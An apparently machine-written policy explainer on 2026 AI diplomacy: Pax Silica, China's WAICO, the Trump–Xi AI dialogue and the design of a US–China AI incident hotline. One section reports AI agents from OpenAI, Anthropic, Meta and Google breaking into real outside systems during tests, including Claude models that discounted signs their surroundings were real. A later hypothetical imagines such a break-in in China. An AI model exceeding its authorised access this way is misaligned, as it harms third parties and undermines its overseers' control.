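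Washington appears to choose members for what they can contribute. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) mentions chipmaking in Japan and South Korea, minerals in Australia, and energy and money in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Chatham House calls this a "coalition of capabilities", held together more by economic interests than by shared democratic values.

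The members' promises are vague. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, they say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology and will cooperate to protect sensitive technology from outsiders. The text is nonbinding and has nothing about testing or limiting models. The nearest thing the group has to a rule on AI development is a separate statement that 35 countries signed in June. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), it commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

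Ten members went a little further on 15 November by signing the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they agreed on broad categories of technology and infrastructure to protect, called for stronger enforcement of national controls and proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience. The signatories mainly worry about theft, disruption and economic coercion, so that group would probably spend more time on ports and factories than on what a model might do by itself. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands did not sign.

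Pax Silica has produced few results so far. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. That is less than 0.05 per cent of what the largest data-centre companies were expected to invest this year. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify and speed up cargo, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the fund Congress had provided, or whether anyone had won the Panama contract by mid-November.

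Critics of Pax Silica want firmer benefits. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* suggests that the Pentagon sign a 20-year purchase agreement with a Canadian or Australian supplier of a mineral such as gallium, so that the supplier can afford to build a plant. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes complaints that the group is unfocused, centred on the United States and closed to Canada and Mexico, but still thinks it is the best-placed grouping of its kind.

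The American AI export programme is meant to provide a more immediate benefit. American companies assemble packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government helps with financing and paperwork. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, told the Hudson Institute that American-led systems should become "the global default". Pax Silica members get a "concierge" service to help them buy.

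As of the spring, though, foreign companies seemed unable to join the groups of firms that sell these packages. The Atlantic Council thinks this makes the programme less attractive to partners. A South Korean government that wants customers for its own AI companies, for example, gets little from a discount on another country's AI. In February Michael Kratsios announced a separate initiative to include partners' companies, but the Commerce Department's March guidance did not mention it.

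Members also can't be sure of keeping the benefits of membership. When ten new partners joined Pax Silica in the last week of June, the Commerce Department's order against foreign use of Anthropic's two newest models was still in force. Tanner and colleagues report from a policy dialogue in July that many signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models. Singapore, a founding member, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and the next day Commerce filed the rule that requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore. In the earlier example, a one-in-five chance of losing the benefit would reduce the value of membership from 6 to 4.

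The Atlantic Council wants Pax Silica to become a common regulatory zone, so that a product approved in one member country could be sold in the others. That access would be valuable, and members could make it conditional on safety tests. But a common zone would require Washington to agree on AI rules with the EU, and the June statement suggests that such an agreement is unlikely.

### China's organisation

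China has set up its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create it, and its headquarters will be there. The founders include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon.

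Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the agreement a treaty. It is a treaty in form, the second on AI alongside the Council of Europe's convention, but its purpose is to found an organisation. The stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and Chinese state media have reported no limit on what members may build.

Premier Li Qiang first proposed WAICO in July 2025, on the day China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan. Most of the plan's thirteen points are about spreading AI through shared infrastructure, open-source software, common standards and training for poorer countries. The plan also recommends assessing risks and sharing information about threats, but sets no thresholds or deadlines. China's planning agency published another plan at this year's conference, covering eight areas of cooperation, one of which is security.

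António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Many governments outside the West agree, and this is probably WAICO's main attraction. But participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues describe pointed out that no Western country and few African ones had signed, and they considered the launch more about optics than commitments.

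So far China offers WAICO's members little that outsiders can't have. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, but they are for developing countries in general. China helps poorer countries most through its open-weight models, which anyone can download without joining. WAICO therefore gives Beijing little power to impose rules, even if it wanted to. The free models do weaken the American coalition, because a government that loses access to Claude can use them instead.

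Some participants in the same dialogue feared that the two groups would divide the world into American and Chinese camps. That hasn't happened yet. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, and its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference. A country can belong to both groups as long as neither asks much of its members. It would have to choose if Washington barred members from buying Chinese chips or Beijing required its partners to use Chinese standards.

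### What leverage do middle powers have?

Countries that don't want to depend on the United States or China could also work together. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, argued at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers should do so because each is weak when it negotiates alone with a great power. Some people want them to pool money and chips in a shared AI laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the physics centre near Geneva. Others suggest that they bargain jointly for access to American models, or refuse to buy models that have not passed common safety tests.

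Leicht thinks coalitions of like-minded states have neither the leverage nor the expertise to constrain the United States or China. He also warns that both countries might see any such effort as an attempt to catch up, and try to stop it. This is a serious problem for a shared laboratory, which would in fact be an expensive attempt to catch up, but less so for common tests. His point about expertise no longer holds for every country, since Britain's AI Security Institute now tests the leading American models before release.

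He is also too quick to dismiss their leverage, as the Netherlands shows. Martindale (2026), in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*, treats Dutch membership as an important addition because chipmakers depend on ASML. The Dutch declined to sign at the first summit, but their trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed in Washington on 23 June 2026. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, reports that in the same week Sjoerdsma was lobbying against the MATCH Act, a bill that would let the United States block some of ASML's sales to China.

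The US and Dutch governments agree that China should not get ASML's best machines. They disagree about older ones, which ASML still sells and services in China. According to Phoenix TV's *荷兰正式加入美方主导的所谓“硅和平”机制* (2026), Sjoerdsma objected that the bill would give Washington power over Dutch national security and Dutch companies' decisions. He wanted voluntary cooperation between equals.

The Netherlands continued to object to US pressure on its export policy after joining the club. In late November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, repeated in Beijing that Washington must not dictate that policy, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Foreign Minister in Beijing* (2026). A day later, with a vote in Congress approaching, the government issued one of its strongest warnings yet over the MATCH Act, The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026) reports.

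The Dutch are using their leverage to protect ASML's sales. If they tried to use it for safety instead, by telling Washington that ASML would ship no more machines to TSMC until American developers accepted outside inspections, nobody would believe the threat. ASML would lose orders from one of its biggest customers at once, while OpenAI might not notice for a year or more, because TSMC could keep producing chips on the machines it already has. Washington could also retaliate quickly, because ASML makes the light source for its best machines in San Diego, and the Netherlands relies on American troops and weapons for its defence.

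Japan and South Korea could make it more believable by joining. Companies in these two countries and the Netherlands make so much of the equipment and memory behind AI chips that no one could replace them within a few years. But Japan and South Korea depend on American protection even more than the Dutch do. The Gulf states are in a similar position. They have cheap energy and large investment funds that American companies want, but they need chips that Washington licenses.

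Middle powers therefore seem better at resisting demands than at making them. The UAE, India and Singapore objected when Biden's diffusion framework put them in its second tier for chip access, and all three are now partners in Pax Silica. They gained better treatment but asked for no change in how anyone develops AI.

### Could a club's rules reach the United States and China?

The strongest objection to all these groups is that they do not restrict frontier development. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of its report, the UN scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A coalition of every other country would control about 10%. Adding the United States could raise that to 85%, but the American government has so far used its own coalition to discourage regulation.

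Supporters reply that clubs can set rules that others adopt later, and there are good precedents. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty, but it publishes a list of countries with weak controls, which makes foreign banks wary of dealing with them. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, and China joined in 2007. China also joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, almost thirty years after seven exporting countries started it.

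In both cases China could get in by following the rules, and it gained something by doing so. Pax Silica makes no such offer, and American chip rules treat careful and careless Chinese developers alike. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an "exclusive small circle" that blockades the supply chain. This description is partisan, but it is fair to say that the group gives China a reason to make its own chips and no reason to test its models.

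A club might do better with American developers, because they need foreign customers. Chatham House argues that the Brussels effect has yet to appear in AI, and that many governments that might have copied the EU have turned away from strict rules. The EU itself has postponed its rules for high-risk uses by 16 months. But companies can follow EU rules outside the EU even if other governments don't copy them, and the tests that American developers run under the EU's code of practice benefit Americans too.

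Making market access conditional on compliance works for duties that cost a company little compared with losing the market, such as running tests, securing model weights and reporting accidents. It would probably fail for a limit on training, because a developer would leave Europe rather than cancel its next model, and the American government would support the developer.

A coalition can also write rules before the great powers want them. Leicht advises preparing narrow measures that leaders could adopt at short notice in a crisis, and involving countries with experience as mediators, such as Switzerland and Qatar. If the EU, Japan and South Korea had spent two years exchanging incident reports in a common format, the United States and China could adopt that format after an accident, even if neither had wanted to join the exchange earlier.

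## What did Trump and Xi agree on AI in 2026?

In 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Both governments published these two commitments in almost the same words. After the November meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had also agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions, but China's official account of the meeting does not include this.

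Most of the evidence comes from readouts, the accounts of a meeting that each government publishes, choosing what to include. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) compares those from May. China called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries in its readouts, while the White House fact sheet left it out. The White House highlighted Chinese commitments on rare earths that the Chinese readouts omitted. An item in only one readout may therefore be genuine, but the government that left it out has not publicly committed to it and can more easily deny it later.

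### What Biden and Xi left behind

Joe Biden and Xi agreed at a meeting near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Brookings, a Washington think tank, warned that "AI" in such talks could mean anything from self-driving cars to ChatGPT to autonomous weapons. It advised officials to pick specific problems on which the two countries could reduce risk and set aside the intractable ones.

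The officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America, co-chaired the meeting with Seth Center of the US State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the US National Security Council, according to the Chinese readout cited by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Geopolitechs inferred that China treated the session mainly as a way to manage relations with Washington, while the Americans wanted a professional exchange about AI safety. That is probably true of the people in charge, but China also brought officials from its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator.

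The session produced no joint statement, shared project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their AI industry. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, agreed to a second session on a visit to China that August. That session never took place under Biden.

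On 16 November 2024, at the APEC summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their readouts. The United States, Britain and France had already made such a commitment, and an American official had publicly asked China to match it. China's agreement was still notable because it had declined to endorse a nonbinding blueprint on military AI two months earlier.

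The statement covers only the decision to launch, not the software that detects an incoming attack or recommends a response. A leader with ten minutes to decide would depend heavily on that software. Both governments also gave up little by agreeing to the statement, since neither is known to have wanted a computer to make the launch decision.

aisafetychina, a newsletter on AI safety in China, credits the Geneva session with producing the nuclear understanding. The link is hard to confirm. The session ended without visible results, the understanding came six months later, and officials had other chances to work on it in between. The newsletter's other point is easier to accept, that the two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks until 2026.

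### Beijing, 14–15 May

American officials said before Trump's trip that they would raise concerns about AI, but did not say which. Bessent was the first to name an aim, telling CNBC on 14 May that the two governments would set up a "protocol" for AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" (Malay Mail, 2026).

Trump was vaguer, telling reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). When a reporter asked what kind, he said the standard ones "that we talk about all the time". The two governments had not formally talked about AI risks for two years, so it is hard to guess what he had in mind. TNW, a technology news site, pointed out that they did not produce the signed text people had been watching for.

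Beijing formally announced the agreement on 19 May, four days after Trump left. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington made no matching announcement at first, and AI is not among the main points that The Asia Group drew from the two sides' readouts. Bessent nevertheless ranked the talks on "AI protocols" among the meeting's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment, aisafetychina reported.

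The two sides seem to have wanted different talks. Bessent wanted to stop dangerous models from reaching criminals and terrorists. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance for the whole world. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, expected a broader agenda than in 2024 and told AFP that officials might compare how they handle AI's effects on society, including on jobs for young people. A single dialogue that covered all of this would become the kind of shapeless discussion that Brookings had warned about.

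### New York, 20 September

The first talks took place in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of US–China trade consultations. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, were meeting to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the next day that the teams had also discussed AI. On 24 September the Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

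The New York talks were the first US–China AI talks of Trump's second term and the first run by trade negotiators. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the talks as the countries' first AI dialogue, but the two sides had discussed AI in Geneva more than two years earlier.

He Yadong gave no details of the AI discussion. On the American side, Bessent focused on setting up the incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

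Putting the talks under the trade mechanism places them with Bessent and He Lifeng, who meet often and have direct access to their presidents, which was less true of the officials in Geneva. They can also weigh AI against chips, tariffs and rare earths. But a trade dispute over soybeans, for example, could now interrupt talks about AI accidents, and economic officials are not an obvious choice for discussing biological weapons or control of nuclear forces. Much depends on which experts they bring, and neither Global Times nor Berkowitz named any.

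### Washington, 24–25 September

Xi's state visit produced the year's firmest text on AI. The White House published a fact sheet late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own list of results the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the AI passages from both, which are nearly identical apart from the points below.

| | White House | Chinese government |
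|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their establishment |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Officials must have negotiated this wording, because two governments writing independently would not have matched so closely. Each side published its own version instead of signing a shared document, and the agreement is not binding. But neither government can easily claim later that it agreed to something else. Both also wrote of a "next" exchange, which suggests they counted the New York talks as the first.

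The stated purpose of the SI Dialogue is to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits. This is broad enough to fit both Guo's interest in developing AI and Bessent's concern about its dangers, and it commits neither side to any topic. The published passage does not include Bessent's aim of keeping models from non-state actors. That aim would have been awkward for China, whose companies publish strong open-weight models.

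The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the White House also announced an agreement between the two sides to call the technology "super intelligence". China's text uses "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Xi may have accepted only that Americans would use Trump's term, or the White House may have overstated what he had accepted. The difference is harmless in a fact sheet but could cause trouble in a treaty, where a limit on "super intelligence" might apply to every chatbot or, in the term's usual sense, to no existing system.

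The two governments separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That work concerns armed forces in general, so it could help in an emergency involving AI, but it is not an AI agreement. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) found more pomp than substance. The visit's other results included two pandas for an American zoo and Chinese purchases of American coal.

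Trump and Xi took different public positions on AI. Xi wanted it to develop under human control. Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, resisted new curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

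Trump's reluctance to regulate AI did not prevent the September agreement because neither part of it is a guardrail as he uses the term. The incident channel is a confidence-building measure that lets each government warn the other about accidents, and the other part commits officials to meet. Both governments can do these things without slowing down any company.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent predicted that the third meeting would advance the SI Dialogue. He also expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) likewise reported that the dialogue would cover testing methods.

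Such an exchange would be useful, but the September texts do not mention testing, so this was an American expectation and not a joint promise. Bessent warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), which also noted that the dialogue carried no commitment to slow AI development.

Xi and Trump met on 19 November on the sidelines of the APEC summit. The official Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls on both countries to communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure AI always stays under human control. The readout presents this as Xi's own view. It also lists a joint result, an "action plan" for what the two sides call a relationship of strategic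 stability, but does not connect the plan to AI.

Trump told Fox News the same day that both leaders backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules, according to a Reuters report summarised in News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). Hours earlier, he had attacked "globalist regulation" of AI in front of other APEC leaders. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted that speech with Xi's appeal for safety cooperation. Trump's two statements are compatible, because a deal with Xi would not put an international body in charge. Trump did not name any rules, and the Chinese embassy's account of the meeting contains no specific new ones either.

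### The military understanding

The next day, again on CNBC, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He called the understanding one of the main achievements of the trip, but described it in more than one way during the interview.

His broadest version was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later he narrowed this further, saying that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

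These versions would have very different effects. Many warships can already shoot down incoming missiles automatically, since a sailor may have only seconds to react. The broadest version might forbid this, while the narrowest would allow it. The broadest might also forbid a drone that chooses whom to kill during a battle that a general has ordered. The narrowest would allow the drone because a human was involved in launching the operation.

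The narrow version is probably right, because it fits what both militaries have been willing to accept. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but did not require a person to approve each strike. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons as those that are lethal, operate without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and evolve by themselves. Few generals would want such a weapon. If the Shenzhen understanding went much further than these positions, both militaries would have to change their plans, and their defence ministries would probably have announced it rather than a treasury secretary.

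China's readout of the meeting doesn't mention military decisions. The closest it comes is Xi's sentence about human control, and Bessent may have given a military meaning to a general principle that Xi has stated many times. Alternatively, the presidents may have discussed weapons explicitly and China may have chosen not to publish it, as it did with rare earths in May. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

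The new understanding is broader than the 2024 Lima statement but weaker. Biden and Xi dealt only with nuclear weapons, whereas Trump and Xi, by Bessent's account, covered every kind of major military action. But the Lima statement affirmed human "control" over a decision, while Bessent spoke only of a human being "involved". An officer with ten seconds to approve a computer-generated plan is involved in the decision but does not really control it. The Lima statement also appeared in both governments' readouts, while the Shenzhen understanding rests on one official's interview.

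Even so, the understanding may have some value. An American officer, and perhaps a Chinese one, who wants to keep people in charge of a new weapon can now cite their president's view. If China published the same sentence, it would become the first understanding between the two countries to cover AI in conventional war. Xi would give up very little by publishing it, given what he already says about human control.

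### Did the November session take place?

Both governments had promised another exchange by or in November. On 17 November, two days before the presidents met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due. Neither Xinhua's readout from Shenzhen nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview the day after the meeting mentions an exchange.

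Bessent travelled to Shenzhen, and officials could still have discussed AI there without announcing a formal session, much as they did on the margins of trade talks in New York. The two governments might also count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. If a separate session took place, neither of these accounts names the attendees or gives a result.

A missed or merely nominal session would be a bad sign, because in 2024 Sullivan also secured a promise of a second session and nothing followed. The current talks have one advantage over those in 2024, since Bessent and He Lifeng have to keep meeting about tariffs anyway and can add AI to the agenda.

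### How firm is each outcome?

The table sorts the year's results by who has confirmed them and how far they have progressed. Items marked "both governments" appear in texts or announcements from each side.

| Meeting | Outcome | Who has confirmed it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Talks between the governments on AI | China formally, Bessent in interviews | Done, starting in New York on 20 September |
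| Washington | The SI Dialogue | Both governments, in matching texts | Set up, but the November session is unconfirmed |
| Washington | The incident channel | Both governments, in matching texts | Promised |
| Washington | Faster work on military crisis communications | Both governments | Promised |
| Washington | Use of the name "super intelligence" | One side (White House) | Announced, but Chinese texts still use "AI" |
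| Before Shenzhen | Exchange of model-testing methods | One side (Bessent) | Expected |
| Shenzhen | Human involvement in major military action | One side (Bessent) | Agreed by his account, without details |
| Shenzhen | "Reasonable" safety rules | One side (Trump, on television) | Discussed |
| Shenzhen | Closer coordination on AI's safety risks | One side (Xi, in China's readout) | Proposed |
| Beijing and Shenzhen | AI chips | Trump in May, press reports in November | Discussed or disputed, with no agreement |

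Everything that both governments have confirmed is about communication. Each item that might affect how people build, test or use AI rests on one government's account. Diplomats often agree first on how to talk, and it would be unfair to expect much more after six months. The dialogue and the channel are also more than Biden and Xi achieved on AI communication, since their one session led to no lasting arrangement. Biden and Xi's nuclear statement remains the clearest agreement between the two countries on what AI must not do.

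### What the presidents left out

Chips are the largest omission from what Trump and Xi agreed. Trump said after the Beijing meeting that Nvidia's H200 had come up, and Bessent confirmed after the Shenzhen meeting that it remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that AI chips and export controls were still in dispute when the November meeting ended. In May, The Asia Group had asked whether Washington was now committed to freezing new export controls. The Commerce Department filed a rule on remote access to chips three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, which suggests that it was not.

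The presidents also set no limit on development. No published text from the three meetings caps training compute, requires a test before release or restricts the publication of model weights. The meetings created no new duties for the companies that build frontier models. Bessent defended this approach after Shenzhen, arguing that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks.

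That argument is hard to reconcile with the aim he had announced in May, because an American lead does not keep Chinese open-weight models away from criminals. Only Beijing could do that, and as far as the published texts show, neither government has proposed that China restrict its models in exchange for access to chips.

Trump may be more flexible about safeguards at home than about a deal with China. News Made Clear reported that in November he indicated he would not veto reasonable AI safeguards from Congress, but objected to measures he thought would destroy trillions of dollars in value. Almost any limit on training frontier models would lower the value of the companies that build them, so on that basis he would probably object to the limits that supporters of a binding agreement want most.

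## How would a US–China channel for AI incidents work?

The incident channel is a direct line on which the American and Chinese governments have promised to warn each other of serious AI accidents. Its main use would be to stop either side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. The governments have published very little about how it would work, so most details have to come from outside proposals and from older hotlines between rival governments.

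### What the two governments have said

The texts from the September summit promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but the White House did not say what would count as an incident, as *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out. The original American proposal was slightly clearer. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), it covered incidents serious enough to qualify as national security events when Bessent put it to He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. By November, according to EconoTimes, Bessent was speaking of prompt warnings about serious accidents with each side's own models.

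Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes found no public statement of what would trigger an alert, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after a warning. Neither government has said what the sender would have to disclose. The official Chinese readout from Shenzhen does not mention the channel, and there is no public sign that it is open.

American officials have been clearer about what they oppose than about what they want. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios wrote after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A binding duty to report incidents is therefore unlikely. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the channel has no means of enforcement or verification. The industry analyst Paul Triolo has suggested going further and creating a crisis mechanism with agreed red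 lines on matters such as cyber operations and stolen models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers this too ambitious for the next phase of talks.

Staffing could be a problem. According to Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while Washington divides the subject among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. The Geneva talks of 2024 did not continue after the change of administration, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the governments had staffed them.

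*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, offers the most detailed public design. The State Department would run the American side with technical help from CAISI, the government's model-testing centre. In China, the Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which already assesses models before release. The two governments would use the channel voluntarily and share only technical facts about incidents.

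### The accidents of 2026

Several of this year's best-known AI accidents began as tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. In June, during training and testing, another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health insurance statistics, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

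Anthropic disclosed four similar cases between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company said that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide their actions. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies* (2026).

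Hugging Face is an American company and Australia is an American ally, so neither had much reason to suspect that Washington had ordered an attack, but a Chinese victim might well suspect it. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent gets into military networks that also serve nuclear forces. The 2022 US nuclear policy review suggests that the United States might answer some non-nuclear strategic attacks with nuclear weapons, so a mistake about who sent the agent could be extremely dangerous.

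### Hotlines and the Incidents at Sea agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963, and it opened that August. The line carried text between teleprinters, although popular films show a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, which left time for careful translation. Each also supplied coding tapes through its embassy, and operators sent test messages every hour.

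The hotline helped in a case much like an AI accident. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. American carrier aircraft took off to help, and Soviet commanders could have mistaken them for a strike force entering the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going and why. The message was short, and Soviet forces nearby could check it against what they saw.

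The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller and more frequent dangers. American and Soviet ships had been harassing each other for years, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other, banned mock attacks and required several days' notice of dangerous exercises. The navies reported incidents to each other through their attachés and met every year to review them. They kept this up after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when much other contact stopped, partly because naval officers ran the talks with little publicity and both navies had crews at risk.

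In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which work around the clock to exchange standard notices about arms control. Al-Sayed thinks an AI channel could copy the centers' short, fixed forms, partly because agreeing on a form would make officials decide what they need to know about an accident.

The record between Washington and Beijing is much worse. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in 2001. The two militaries have their own telephone link, but a caller must give 48 hours' notice. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. His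 ministry later said the shooting had not created a "proper atmosphere" for talking.

All these lines worked technically, but Beijing treated answering as a political favour it could withdraw when it was angry. Moscow generally treated the hotline as something both sides needed most when relations were bad. For an AI channel to work, Beijing would have to answer even when relations are bad, and better equipment won't bring that about.

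### If the break-in had been in China

Suppose one of Anthropic's test models had broken into the computers of a shipping company in Ningbo. Anthropic's account includes no such case, but this example differs from the real ones only in the victim's location.

The people running a hacking test would first have to notice that a break-in was real, which is harder than usual because its log looks much like the log of a successful simulation. The shipping company might discover the intruder sooner. Chinese rules give most network operators four hours to report a large incident, whereas the American state laws mostly allow days, so Beijing could be investigating an intrusion from American computers before anyone in Washington had heard of it. The channel should therefore carry questions as well as warnings, although the governments have so far spoken only of warnings.

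For the channel to work, Anthropic would then have to tell the US government, which no general federal law requires it to do. A report under California law would go to a state emergency office. In practice the company would probably call CAISI, which tests its models. Al-Sayed sees this reliance on companies as the biggest difference from nuclear notices, in which governments describe their own actions. With AI, companies hold the facts, and some of this year's break-ins became known only because the companies reported themselves. She considers a channel pointless unless governments also regulate the developers. Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic reporting is weak but would start the channel anyway, because fixing reporting first could take too long. They seem right about a voluntary channel, since a government that learns of only half the accidents can still warn others about those.

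Next, officials would decide whether to warn Beijing, and much would depend on the threshold they used. A break-in at one shipping company that did no damage would probably not count as a national security event. It would also fall outside the definition that Elmgren and Koh propose, which requires danger to life or property and an urgent large-scale response. Yet this is the kind of accident that has been happening. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* would also allow alerts about near misses, if they reveal a poorly controlled risk that matters to other developers or countries. Two levels of notification would probably work best. Any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into a system in the other country would get a routine notice within a few days, while a threat to lives, critical infrastructure or military networks would get an immediate alert.

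The State Department would send the notice as text. It might divide the facts like this:

| Subject | In the notice | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| The event | An AI agent entered a named system between two stated times | The test's instructions and purpose |
| Responsibility | A private company ran the test, and no government ordered the break-in | The names of employees |
| Technical traces | Network addresses the agent used and files it changed | How it got in, until the software's maker has fixed the flaw |
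| Current state | The company has disconnected the agent | How the company monitors its models |

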